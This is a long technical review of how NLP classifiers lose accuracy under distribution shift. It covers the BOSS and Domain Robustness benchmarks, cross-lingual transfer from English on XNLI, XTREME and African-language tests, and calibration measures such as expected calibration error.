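AdvCivil is the exception, with accuracy falling along two separate lines as accuracy on Civil Comments rises. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models become more accurate on Civil Comments by relying on spurious clues, which the adversarial edits remove. They did not test this explanation, and a difference in the share of toxic comments could produce the same pattern.

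About 84% of the comments in AdvCivil are probably toxic, compared with 8% in the full Civil Comments data. Liu and colleagues set aside 300 of AdvCivil's 823 comments and tested compressed versions of Llama 2 on the other 523. Many different versions scored exactly 15.87%, or 83 comments correct, most likely because they labeled every comment harmless and only 83 were.

Suppose a model flags a share q of comments completely at random. If BOSS's Civil Comments test set is also about 8% toxic, its expected accuracies are:

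Civil Comments = 0.08q + 0.92(1 − q) = 0.92 − 0.84q

AdvCivil = 0.84q + 0.16(1 − q) = 0.16 + 0.68q

A model that flags no comments as toxic scores 92% on Civil Comments and 16% on AdvCivil, while one that flags every comment scores 8% and 84%. Changing how often models flag comments can therefore produce a downward-sloping straight line when scores on the two datasets are plotted against each other, even if none of the models can recognise toxicity.

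Two of the prompted models in BOSS are close to the ends of this line. LLaMA-7B scored 89.7% and 20.2% when given solved examples, and T0-3B scored 10.6% and 80.9%. The fine-tuned T5 scored 87.2% and 57.5%, well above the line, so it has learned something about toxicity. Shortcuts may still explain part of the pattern among fine-tuned models. Repeating the experiment with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments in both test sets would help separate the two explanations.

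All the fitted lines warrant some caution because Yuan and colleagues removed outliers by hand to make the patterns clearer. The relation also depends on what a developer changes. Stacey and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 NLI examples and found that more data improved ID accuracy but not robustness.

### Five alternatives to ordinary training

Yuan and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with five methods meant to improve robustness. EDA creates extra training texts by replacing, inserting, swapping and deleting words. FreeLB slightly changes the model's word vectors in ways that increase the loss, then trains the model on the changed vectors. Label smoothing discourages complete confidence in the training label, and focal loss gives less weight to examples that are already easy for the model. The fifth method, a model ensemble, is related to the product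 of experts used for NLI.

The table below counts the OOD test sets on which each method beat ordinary training, and averages the change in score:

| Method | OOD sets improved | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | 9 of 15 | +0.9 |
| Label smoothing | 7 of 15 | −0.2 |
| Focal loss | 8 of 15 | −0.4 |
| EDA | 2 of 6 | −1.9 |
| Ensemble | 1 of 9 | −10.5 |

EDA and the ensemble do not apply to named entities or question answering. The EDA row also leaves out toxicity because all four published scores are identical to those of ordinary training, which is probably a copying error. The ensemble's scores on ContractNLI and WANLI are suspicious too, because both are exactly 17.79%. Without those two sets, the ensemble's average loss is 4.3 points.

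FreeLB improved 13 of 20 scores when the five ID tests are included, and no other method improved more than nine. Yuan and colleagues therefore say that only FreeLB helps on over half the datasets. This is weak evidence that FreeLB makes models more robust, because a method would improve at least nine of the 15 OOD scores about 30% of the time if each result were a coin toss.

FreeLB's largest gain was 6.1 points on AdvCivil, but its scores on the other three toxicity tests fell. A model that flags more comments could produce this pattern without getting better at recognising toxicity. The preprint also reports what it presents as the same AdvCivil result for ordinary fine-tuning as both 57.5% and 50.7%, a difference larger than FreeLB's gain. Yuan and colleagues' broader conclusion, that ordinary fine-tuning remains a strong baseline, is better supported and agrees with the results on Amazon-WILDS.

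### The published version and later use

BOSS appeared at NeurIPS in December 2023. In the abstract of that version, Yuan and colleagues report the same five tasks, 20 datasets, three common patterns and five training methods as in the preprint. Their main conclusions are also unchanged, including that prompted models are often the better choice on OOD data. The inconsistencies in model size and toxicity scores come from the preprint, so anyone comparing a new model with BOSS's baselines should check which version the baseline scores come from.

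Researchers still use and cite the suite. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) includes it among current OOD benchmarks. Liu and colleagues used it to study quantization, which compresses a model by storing its parameters with fewer bits. Some quantization methods need a small sample of text to limit the errors this causes, and they varied the source of that sample. A sample from the same dataset as the test did not always give the best score. Their "distribution shift" is between this sample and the test data, so their results provide little evidence about the shift from a labelled training set.

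In *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024) used BOSS for its original purpose. They fine-tuned BERT on the Amazon data, and its accuracy fell from 90.4% on Amazon to an average of 52.1% on the three OOD sentiment sets. They then had a language model rewrite each test item four times in the style of the training reviews and averaged BERT's predictions over the original and the rewrites, which raised OOD accuracy to 57.2%. The method recovered only 5 of the 38 percentage points, which suggests that unfamiliar style is a small part of the problem, unless the rewrites also lost some of the meaning.

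A second experiment by O'Brien and colleagues controls for difficulty better. They took the test articles from AG News, a dataset for sorting news by topic, and had a language model turn them into social media posts, so every post has a matching article with the same label. BERT, trained on the original news, scored 94.4% on the articles and 88.6% on the posts, a drop of 5.8 points. News topics may be easier to recognise than sentiment, so this drop is not directly comparable with the 38-point drop on BOSS. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that choosing datasets by low similarity does not rule out test items that would be hard even without a shift.

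## The Domain Robustness benchmark: whether a drop comes from the shift or from harder data

BOSS tests each task in only one direction, from a training set on which models do well to test sets on which they do badly. With this design, a drop caused by the shift looks the same as one caused by harder test data. Calderon and colleagues built the Domain Robustness benchmark to separate the two causes. For NLI, they found that differences in difficulty between domains explain most of the variation in the source drop, which is the fall in performance from the source domain to the target domain.

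### Every domain as source and target

The benchmark has seven tasks, which include classifying texts and single words, answering questions, and generating text. Each task has several domains that differ in topic, and every domain serves as both source and target. Every domain supplies the same number of training examples, which keeps the target drop from being understated, and the labels are balanced, which rules out label shift.

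The published version, from November 2024, covers 21 models, while a preprint from earlier that year covered 18. Calderon and colleagues count over 14,000 domain shifts, but seven tasks would need about 45 domains each to supply that many different pairs. The count must therefore include the same pairs many times, and results from several models on one pair are not independent evidence about how harmful shifts usually are.

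The benchmark tests every pair in both directions, so differences in difficulty cancel out in the average drop, as with the film reviews. A source drop can still exaggerate the harm from a single shift, or from the shifts in a benchmark that only goes from easy data to hard data.

### Small losses on two tasks and a large one on the third

DeBERTa-large, a fine-tuned model, had the following average F1 scores on three of the tasks:

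| Task | Same domain | New domain | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96.2 | 94.1 | 2.1 |
| NLI | 90.4 | 88.9 | 1.5 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | 72.0 | 50.2 | 21.8 |

The losses on sentiment and NLI are far smaller than BOSS's average source drop of 34 points, and the NLI result agrees with earlier experiments on MultiNLI's genres. But a small average doesn't rule out a large drop on one pair of domains. A task with five domains has 20 ordered pairs, so a 20-point drop on one of them would add only one point to the average.

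In aspect-based sentiment, the model has to find the words that name what the writer is judging, such as "battery" in a laptop review, and decide whether the opinion of each is positive or negative. Words like "great" and "awful" mean much the same in most domains, but a model trained on restaurant reviews has learned to mark words like "waiter" and "pasta", and its training gave it little basis for marking "battery" or "hinge". This probably explains most of the 21.8 points.

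Harder target data can't explain that average, because differences in difficulty between domains cancel out. Differences in labelling might explain some of it. Annotators have to decide whether "restaurant" in "a lovely restaurant" counts as an aspect. If they decide differently in different domains, a model trained on the target domain will learn that domain's convention, while a model trained on another domain won't.

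### Prompts with examples from another domain

For a prompted model, the shift is a difference in domain between the solved examples in the prompt and the text to be classified. Calderon and colleagues tested this on three domains, with 600 test examples per task. On sentiment, GPT-4's F1 fell from 95.2 with examples from the same domain to 94.7 with examples from another. The best fine-tuned model fell from 95.5 to 91.7. These scores are not directly comparable with DeBERTa-large's averages above, which cover more domains.

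GPT-4's half-point loss amounts to about three of 600 texts, so it is indistinguishable from zero. Its three-point lead in new domains is better evidence, because it is roughly twice the standard error if we treat the scores as independent accuracies. On other tasks too, fine-tuned models did best in their own domain, and prompted models often did better outside it.

A small drop is weaker evidence of robustness for a prompted model than for a fine-tuned one. A model that ignored the examples in its prompt would have a target drop of zero, whatever its accuracy. GPT-4 has also very likely seen many product reviews in pretraining, so changing the topic of a few examples may not show it anything unfamiliar. For prompted models, the score in the new domain is more useful than the drop.

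### Four combinations of signs

The source drop and the target drop can each be positive or negative, which gives four scenarios. All four occur in results from other benchmarks. Two of the rows below come from BOSS, where Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) two kinds of prompt, one with solved examples from the source dataset and the other with examples from the target's own training data. The drops are calculated from unrounded scores where available.

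| Shift and model | SS | ST | TT | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI to SNLI, ESIM | 72.3 | 60.7 | 86.7 | 11.6 | 26.0 |
| Amazon reviews to SemEval tweets, GPT-3 | 84.6 | 68.9 | 65.1 | 15.7 | −3.7 |
| Four Amazon categories to pet supplies, BERT | 75.4 | 76.8 | 78.8 | −1.4 | 2.0 |
| Few-NERD to CoNLL, GPT-3 | 48.6 | 57.1 | 55.8 | −8.5 | −1.3 |

When a model trained on MultiNLI is tested on SNLI, both drops are positive. The model scores lower on SNLI than on MultiNLI, and lower on SNLI than a model trained on SNLI, so either measure would reveal a problem.

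With the tweets, only the source drop is positive. GPT-3 loses almost 16 points when it moves from reviews to tweets, but it does even worse when given examples from the tweets. The source of the examples therefore can't explain the loss. Either the tweets or their labels are harder for GPT-3, so the loss isn't evidence of poor robustness.

When the target domain is pet supplies, only the target drop is positive. The model scores higher on pet supply reviews than on its source domain, but training on labelled pet supply reviews would still raise its score on them by two points.

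From Few-NERD to CoNLL, both drops are negative, which means the model did better on CoNLL than on Few-NERD and did not benefit from CoNLL examples. CoNLL may be easier because it has fewer entity types.

### Difficulty and the variance of the source drop

For fine-tuned models on NLI, Calderon and colleagues found that the difference in difficulty between domains, SS − TT, explains 83% of the variance in the source drop and 6% in the target drop. Some of this contrast follows from the definitions, since the source drop equals the target drop plus this difference. Chance errors in SS also shift the source drop and the difficulty difference in the same direction.

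The two percentages do contain one piece of information that is not built in. Because the drops differ by exactly SS − TT, the variance that difficulty leaves unexplained must be the same for both:

0.17 · Var(SD) = 0.94 · Var(TD)

Var(TD) ≈ 0.18 · Var(SD)

The target drop's standard deviation is only about 43% of the source drop's. Ranking these NLI shifts by source drop therefore mostly ranks genres by how hard they are.

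Calderon and colleagues warn that the target drop can be above zero even when the percentage is high, so a high percentage does not show that the shifts are harmless. If every shift had a target drop of exactly 10 points, difficulty would explain all the variance of the source drop, but every model would still be 10 points worse than one trained on the target domain. Judging the harm therefore also requires the average target drop, which is 1.5 points for DeBERTa-large on NLI.

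The 83% figure also describes mild changes of domain, so it can't be used to attribute five sixths of a drop on BOSS's legal contracts to difficulty.

### Whether benchmarks should select hard shifts

Calderon and colleagues object to testing on challenge sets and to measuring only the source drop. Both can make models look more fragile than they are. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) makes a stronger objection to test sets that, like ANLI's, consist of a model's errors. Annotators often disagree about matters of judgement, so even a careful person would score zero on a test set made up only of items on which they were outvoted. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on such data are meaningless as measures of capability, but acknowledges that whether the data is useful for comparing models is a separate question.

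Yuan and colleagues reasonably defend hard suites, arguing that easy shifts lead researchers to overestimate robustness and that a benchmark must be difficult enough to remain useful as models improve.

*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* examines 101 pairs of training and test data, found by searching 177 papers, and fine-tunes 19 models. On 14 of the out-of-distribution (OOD) pairs, at least one model scored above 90% on familiar data and lost no more than 3% on the new data. The study recommends against using these pairs in further robustness research. Other pairs still cause large losses, including almost all of those for paraphrases and fact-checking. The pairs with OOD accuracy below 44% all use challenge sets, which may not represent an ordinary change of genre.

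Even among models with at least 85% accuracy on familiar data, the best score on ANLI's third round was 49.6%, and the best on two of the three parts of HANS was about 71%. (The same table gives 98.9% for the whole of HANS, which can't be right if two of its three equal parts are that low.)

The rule for retiring the 14 pairs uses the source drop, so it could miss a target drop. WILDS's clothing reviews, for example, had a source drop of only 0.2 points but a target drop of 7.8. High accuracy on the new data limits the size of a missed drop, because a model that scores 87% there can't be more than 13 points behind one trained on that domain.

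Choosing test sets and choosing what to compare the scores with are separate decisions, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. Koh and colleagues chose shifts with large drops for WILDS and also argued for holding the test data fixed. One of their image tasks is to find heads of wheat in photos, which is harder where wheat grows densely. A model might do badly on North American fields for that reason alone, whether it was trained in Europe or North America.

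BOSS's own results show how much the comparison matters. Ten of its OOD test sets have scores for both kinds of prompt:

| Model | Average source drop | Average target drop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 12.2 | −1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo) | 12.0 | 1.1 |

Almost none of the 12-point loss comes from using examples from the wrong dataset. The exceptions are GPT-3.5's results on question answering, where examples from the target dataset added 3.5 points on AdvQA and 6.3 on NewsQA. Yuan and colleagues suggest that these examples show the model the usual length or style of the questions. A model can learn much less from a few examples than from a full training set, so the target drops for fine-tuned models could be far larger.

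Calderon and colleagues have the better argument about measurement, and Yuan and colleagues are right that a benchmark needs shifts on which models fail. A benchmark could satisfy both by choosing shifts with a large target drop. Aspect-based sentiment would qualify, and its drop comes from ordinary changes of topic rather than from examples written to fool a model.

### What the target drop needs, and when it misleads

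If there is too little labelled target data to train a good local model, the measured target drop will be too small. Developers often lack this data, which may be why the shift is a problem in the first place.

Plentiful target data can mislead in the other direction if it contains shortcuts. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) took models trained on ordinary data and trained them further on small samples from challenge sets. After 100 examples from an NLI set meant to test numerical reasoning, ESIM had closed the whole performance gap, but its accuracy on ordinary NLI had fallen substantially.

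ESIM probably did not learn arithmetic from 100 examples. More than a third of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", 95% of those were neutral, and three simple rules were enough to get over 80% right. A target drop calculated from such a model would mostly measure what the original model lost by not having learned the test set's quirks.

The same experiments show how the target drop could be small even when accuracy is poor. Extra training on NLI pairs with spelling errors barely improved results on similar pairs, even for a version of ESIM that read individual characters. A model trained on misspelled text might therefore do nearly as badly as one trained on clean text, giving a target drop near zero. A company whose customers often misspell words would still need to know ST, the accuracy it will actually get. The target drop only helps it decide whether to label more of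 its own data.

Two other sets added phrases such as "and true is true" to the hypothesis. On these, training on 100 examples closed over 90% of ESIM's gap without harming its ordinary accuracy. Liu and colleagues conclude that these sets exposed something missing from the training data, whereas the spelling errors exposed a weakness in the models.

When there is enough labelled target data to test a model but not to train one, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer another way to divide up the loss. They train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, then give the most weight to inputs that it can't confidently assign to either. This produces a shared distribution S. If R_S and R_T are the model's expected errors for a given input under the source's and the target's labels, then

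increase in error = (E_S[R_S] − E_source[R_S]) + E_S[R_T − R_S] + (E_target[R_T] − E_S[R_T])

Here E is an average over the inputs named in its subscript. The first bracket is large if the target has more of the inputs that were already hard in the source. The middle term measures changes in the correct label for similar inputs, and the last bracket measures extra errors on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

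Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data and satellite images. It may be less useful for text, where a classifier can often recognise the source almost perfectly. Fomin's classifier did so for 96.6% of prompts. The two sources would then share very few inputs, and the estimates would depend heavily on those few. The final bracket also can't separate unfamiliar text from text that any model would find hard. Telling them apart still requires a model trained on the target data.

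## Classifiers trained in English and tested in other languages

A change of language replaces nearly every word that a classifier saw in training, while the task is meant to stay the same. In zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, a developer takes a model pretrained on many languages, fine-tunes it only on labelled English text, and tests it in other languages. This can work because the pretrained network often represents sentences in different languages similarly when their meanings are similar. An output layer that has learned to recognise contradictions in English may then also recognise them in Swahili.

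Hu, Ruder and colleagues (2020), in *XTREME*, measure the loss by the transfer gap:

transfer gap = accuracy in English − average accuracy in the other languages

In the earlier notation, this is an average source drop with English as the source. If every language has translations of the same test items, differences in difficulty should mostly cancel out. But translation can itself make items harder, and this matters a lot.

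Multilingual BERT loses about 17 points on average when it is trained in English and tested in other languages, whereas English BERT loses almost nothing when tested on MultiNLI genres it wasn't trained on.

### XNLI and its two translation baselines

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) built the standard test, *XNLI*. They collected 7,500 new English sentence pairs from MultiNLI's pool of crowd workers, 750 for each of that dataset's ten genres. Professional translators then translated the pairs into 14 other languages, working on premises and hypotheses separately so that the context of one would not influence the translation of the other. Each translated pair kept the label of its English original.

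A label copied from an English pair to its translation is wrong if the translation changes the meaning. In one English pair, "upright" followed from "standing", but the Chinese translation said "sitting upright", which made the pair a contradiction. Such cases seem to be rare, because bilingual annotators who relabelled small samples agreed with the original label almost as often on French pairs (83%) as on English ones (85%).

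Conneau and colleagues compared three approaches, all based on LSTMs. **Translate-train** machine-translates the English training set into the target language and trains a classifier on the result. **Translate-test** machine-translates each test item into English and runs a classifier trained in English on it. The third approach trains an encoder for each language to match the English encoder's output, so that the English classifier can use the new encoder's output directly. The English classifier scored 73.7% on English test items.

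| Approach | French (%) | Swahili (%) | Urdu (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate-test | 70.4 | 61.8 | 59.3 |
| Translate-train | 68.3 | 58.2 | 56.6 |
| Aligned encoders | 67.7 | 55.7 | 58.4 |

Translate-test was best in all 14 languages, but it needs a translation system every time someone uses the classifier.

### Multilingual BERT and XLM-R

Multilingual BERT (mBERT) learned from Wikipedia in about 100 languages. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, introduced XLM-R, which learned from far more text, collected from the web. Both models predate today's language models by several years, but many later studies still use them as baselines. Their XNLI accuracies after fine-tuning in English were:

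| Test language | mBERT (%) | XLM-R (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 82.1 | 89.1 |
| Spanish | 74.3 | 85.1 |
| French | 73.8 | 84.1 |
| Bulgarian | 68.9 | 84.0 |
| German | 71.1 | 83.9 |
| Greek | 66.4 | 82.9 |
| Russian | 69.0 | 81.2 |
| Vietnamese | 69.5 | 80.8 |
| Chinese | 69.3 | 80.2 |
| Arabic | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Turkish | 61.6 | 79.6 |
| Thai | 55.8 | 78.1 |
| Hindi | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Swahili | 50.4 | 73.9 |
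| Urdu | 58.0 | 73.8 |
| Average without English | 65.2 | 80.3 |

The transfer gap fell from 16.9 points with mBERT to 8.8 with XLM-R. XLM-R's larger size explains only part of the drop, since a smaller version with a transformer the size of mBERT's had a gap of 10.3.

The XLM-R paper acknowledges that the developers used labelled development data in the target languages to choose which training checkpoint to keep, so these results are not strictly zero-shot.

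### XTREME and the missing target drop

XNLI covers one task, and its only training data outside English is machine-translated. XTREME combines nine tasks and 40 languages. Some of its tasks have real training data in the target languages, so it is possible to estimate a target drop. The table gives mBERT's average F1 across languages for tagging parts of speech, recognising named entities, and answering questions in the dataset TyDiQA:

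| Task | Trained in English | 1,000 target examples | Full target training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 71.5 | 87.6 | 89.8 |
| Named entities | 62.2 | 77.9 | 88.3 |
| Question answering | 59.7 | 58.7 | 74.5 |

Training in the target language raises scores by 15 to 26 points, so harder test sets in some languages don't fully explain the gap on these tasks. Training on a thousand labelled sentences recovers most of the loss in part-of-speech tagging but none in question answering.

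Hu and colleagues checked whether mBERT fails on the same XNLI items in every language. Of the development items it got right in English, it got an average of 71.8% right in the other languages. Its errors in those languages therefore include many items whose reasoning it could handle in English.

By April 2021, better models had raised XTREME scores considerably, but mostly on retrieval tasks such as finding a sentence's translation. In *XTREME-R*, Ruder, Constant and colleagues (2021) therefore replaced two of the easier tasks with three harder ones and extended the benchmark to 50 languages. They attribute part of the remaining gap between English and other languages to training only on English. Models trained on each language's own data perform more evenly across languages.

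### What causes the gap

The amount of pretraining text in a language is the best-supported explanation for why scores differ between languages. Hu and colleagues found that mBERT's score in a language had a correlation of about 0.8 with the number of Wikipedia articles in that language for most tasks, but only about 0.35 for part-of-speech tagging and named entity recognition.

The XLM-R paper reports an experiment, which is more convincing than a correlation. Conneau and colleagues pretrained the same seven-language model once on Wikipedia and once on their larger web collection. With the web collection, XNLI accuracy rose from 60.8% to 71.2% in Swahili and from 62.3% to 66.9% in Urdu, compared with 82.3% to 85.7% in English. The web text also differs from Wikipedia in style, so quantity may not explain the whole improvement.

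Even supposedly English models benefit from text in other languages that ends up in their pretraining data by accident. *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (2022) found that RoBERTa's performance in a language correlated more strongly with the amount of text in that language in its pretraining data than with the language's similarity to English.

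**Language similarity** is harder to isolate because mBERT transfers best to Germanic, Romance and Slavic languages, which also tend to have a lot of text online. *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (2025) found that similarity in syntax predicted transfer less well than the amount of pretraining text did, and that the two were highly correlated. *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026) calls linguistic proximity an inconsistent predictor because its effect varies by task and transfer sometimes works well between unrelated languages with different scripts.

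**Script and tokenisation** affect how many pieces a word is split into. A multilingual model splits text into tokens from a shared vocabulary, and words from a language with few entries there break into many short fragments. In the XLM-R experiments, enlarging the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens while holding the total number of parameters constant raised average XNLI accuracy by 2.8 points. *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* (2020) found that giving mBERT a tokeniser made for one language improved its results in 20 of 24 combinations of language and task. Those models were trained and tested in the same language, so the result does not measure transfer between languages.

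Transfer between languages does not require a shared vocabulary. *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations* (2019) describes a model pretrained only in English, for which new token vectors were learned from unlabelled text in a second language while the rest of the model stayed frozen. When the model was fine-tuned in English and then given the new vectors, its results on XNLI were competitive with those of joint multilingual pretraining.

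**Shared capacity** is the fourth cause. Adding languages to a model of fixed size leaves fewer parameters for each. Going from 7 to 15 languages helped, especially for languages with little text, but by 100 languages average XNLI accuracy had fallen from 71.8% to 67.7%. Conneau and colleagues call this the curse of multilinguality. A wider network let a 30-language model match the 7-language one, but an even wider 100-language model still scored lower.

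Developers also have to divide training time between languages. XLM-R samples a language with n sentences at a rate proportional to n^0.3, so a language with 1,000 times as much text appears only about eight times as often. Raising the exponent improves performance in English and French but lowers it in Swahili and Urdu.

### How translation changes the test

Translating XNLI's premises and hypotheses separately was meant to protect the labels, but it also reduced the number of words each pair shares. For example, if both English sentences contain "car", one Spanish translation may use "coche" and the other "auto", both of which are correct. The pair's label stays the same, but NLI models will predict entailment less often because they tend to treat word overlap as a sign of it.

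Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, found this pattern in XLM-R. A third of XNLI's pairs are entailments. The model predicted entailment for 32.4% of the English pairs but 27.0% of the translated ones, and it predicted neutral too often. Adjusting the model's bias toward each label until its predictions matched the true proportions raised average accuracy from 81.0% to 82.4%. This correction helps diagnose the problem, but the resulting accuracy isn't a fair score because the adjustment used the test set's label proportions.

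They then machine-translated the English training set into Spanish and back to make it resemble translated text, and trained XLM-R on the resulting English paraphrases. Its accuracy in English barely changed, but its transfer gap on the development set fell from 10.0 to 7.6 points. The training data still had no labelled examples in any other language, so about a quarter of the original gap came from a mismatch between original and translated text that retraining could fix.

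Artetxe and colleagues had native speakers write 2,490 NLI pairs in Spanish, then had professionals translate them into English. The XLM-R classifier trained in English scored higher on the Spanish originals (81.0%) than on the English translations (77.5%).

The two test sets can be combined for a rough estimate. Let g be the accuracy lost by moving from English to Spanish, and t the accuracy lost by moving from original to translated text. If both losses are the same size in the two datasets, then

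XNLI: g + t = 90.5 − 85.5 = 5.0

Spanish-written set: t − g = 81.0 − 77.5 = 3.5

This gives t ≈ 4.3 and g ≈ 0.8. On this estimate, most of XLM-R's loss in Spanish comes from translation, and less than a point comes from the language itself. Spanish is close to English and has plenty of pretraining text, so translation probably accounts for a much smaller share of the loss in Swahili or Urdu.

The artefact also appears to explain at least part of translate-train's advantage over zero-shot transfer, which had seemed to come from training in the target language. Artetxe and colleagues trained XLM-R on machine-translated Finnish, which is not an XNLI language, and it averaged 82.4% on the XNLI test set. They listed the same score for XLM-R trained on translations into all the test languages, and 80.1% for zero-shot transfer. The XLM-R paper now gives 83.6% and 80.9% for those two methods. By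 those figures, training on Finnish gives a little over half of the gain.

On the test set originally written in Spanish, where translation artefacts cannot raise scores, classifiers trained on machine-translated Spanish scored 81.3%, compared with 81.1% for Finnish and 81.0% for the original English. Training in the target language made almost no difference here.

Translated training data also has drawbacks. After training on paraphrases made by translating English into Finnish and back, XLM-R relied less on word overlap, but its accuracy on a challenge set about antonyms fell from 78.4% to 60.6%. The effect of translation also depends on how translators work, and it was smaller for question answering, where they saw the passage and the question together.

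### African languages

Swahili is the only African language in XNLI apart from Arabic. For *IrokoBench*, Adelani, Ojo and colleagues (2024) created AfriXNLI by having professionals translate 600 XNLI test items into 15 more African languages. They fine-tuned AfroXLMR-76L, a 559-million-parameter model pretrained on all these languages, on about 400,000 English pairs. They also prompted GPT-4o with the items in each language and with machine translations of them into English.

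| Language | AfroXLMR-76L (%) | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-4o, translate-test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.2 | 89.2 | – |
| French | 83.3 | 82.3 | 73.8 |
| Amharic | 78.5 | 71.8 | 63.8 |
| Hausa | 73.3 | 75.2 | 54.8 |
| Swahili | 73.3 | 71.5 | 58.5 |
| Luganda | 68.0 | 69.8 | 54.3 |
| Yoruba | 63.2 | 64.5 | 53.5 |
| Twi | 59.5 | 55.8 | 45.7 |
| Ewe | 58.3 | 45.0 | 42.8 |
| Wolof | 51.8 | 52.7 | 38.8 |
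| Lingala | 33.3 | 32.7 | 32.3 |
| Average of 16 African languages | 65.7 | 64.3 | 52.1 |

The Lingala scores are almost certainly wrong. Every model in the detailed results scores at chance, even after translation into English, yet GPT-4o scored 61.0% in Lingala on AfriMMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions from the same project. Mismatched labels or sentence pairs would explain this better than the lack of pretraining text that Adelani and colleagues suggest. Without Lingala, the gap between English and the average for the African languages is 20.3 points for AfroXLMR-76L and 22.8 for GPT-4o, far more than the translation effect estimated for Spanish.

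Ewe, Twi and Wolof each have less than 50 million characters of web text in the data that Adelani and colleagues consulted, which fits the earlier evidence about pretraining. Luganda has equally little, but both models do about as well on it as on several languages with more text.

The languages used in pretraining can matter more than the labeled training data. AfroXLMR-76L scored 70.8% in Southern Sotho. *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation* (2026) tested an XLM-R model fine-tuned on XNLI, and it scored about 31% in Southern Sotho, no better than guessing.

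Translate-test is no longer reliably the best approach either. It lowered GPT-4o's average by 12.2 points but raised the average of the open model Gemma 2 27B by 6.2. Poor translation can't fully explain GPT-4o's drop, because the same approach lowered AfroXLMR-76L's average by only 2.1 points.

### Recent language models

For a prompted model, the difference between its scores in English and in other languages measures how unevenly it performs, whatever the cause, rather than how well it transfers from English labels. Post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, may make performance more uneven. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared models before and after this stage on grammar tests in 101 languages and found that scores fell substantially more in low-resource languages.

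On widely used languages, the best models have nearly closed the gap. Anthropic tested its 2025 models on professional translations of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and reported each score as a percentage of the same model's English score:

| Language | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.1 | 98.2 | 96.4 |
| Arabic | 97.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 |
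| Hindi | 96.8 | 96.7 | 92.4 |
| Swahili | 89.8 | 91.1 | 78.3 |
| Yoruba | 80.3 | 79.7 | 52.7 |

These percentages make the low scores look better than they are, because guessing gets 25% of four-option questions right. If Haiku's English accuracy were 90%, its Yoruba accuracy would be about 47%, only a third as far above chance.

*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) extended the exam to 42 languages, and professionals checked and corrected some of the translations. Anthropic uses this version for newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, on its *Multilingual support* page.

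Simple classification tasks can also be close to solved in some African languages. According to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Fact-checking is harder. In *AfrIFact* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged claims about culture and news with the evidence supplied, and scored about 98 in English but averaged about 82 in ten African languages. Its lowest score was about 71, in Swahili. A shortage of pretraining text can't easily explain why it did worse in Swahili than in Wolof and Twi, so the Swahili claims or their labels may be harder.

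*Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (2026) tested three models on comprehension in 12 languages, and scores were higher in several Romance languages than in English.

Tests written separately in each language avoid translation artefacts and can cover local knowledge, but their difficulty is harder to control than that of parallel items. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning that more than 350 researchers built by hand, therefore includes both kinds. One part contains questions written separately for each language, over half of which refer to local foods, customs or other cultural details. The other contains less culture-specific questions translated into 131 language varieties. Leading models did well overall, but their accuracy on the translated questions differed by as much as 68% between languages.

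## Whether confidence scores stay reliable under domain shift

Most classifiers output a probability for each label, and the probability of the chosen label is the classifier's confidence. A loss of accuracy on unfamiliar text does less harm if confidence falls with it. For example, a website can accept the confident predictions and send the rest to a moderator, as long as high confidence still means high accuracy on text from a new source. In most of the tests below, confidence falls less than accuracy, but the gap between them is not always largest where accuracy falls most.

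### Expected calibration error

A classifier is calibrated if 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sort n predictions into bins B₁ to B_M by confidence, then average the gaps between accuracy and confidence:

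ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 reviews:

| Confidence bin | Reviews | Average confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60 | 55 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80 | 70 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 90–100% | 500 | 95 | 90 | 5 | 2.5 |

The ECE is 6.5 points. Because the classifier is overconfident in every bin, this equals its average confidence (83.5%) minus its overall accuracy (77%).

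Confidence scores can have a low ECE and still not help anyone find errors. If a classifier with 77% accuracy gave every review a confidence of 77%, its ECE would be zero, but the scores would not show which reviews to check. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, which here is the probability that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than a random wrong one.

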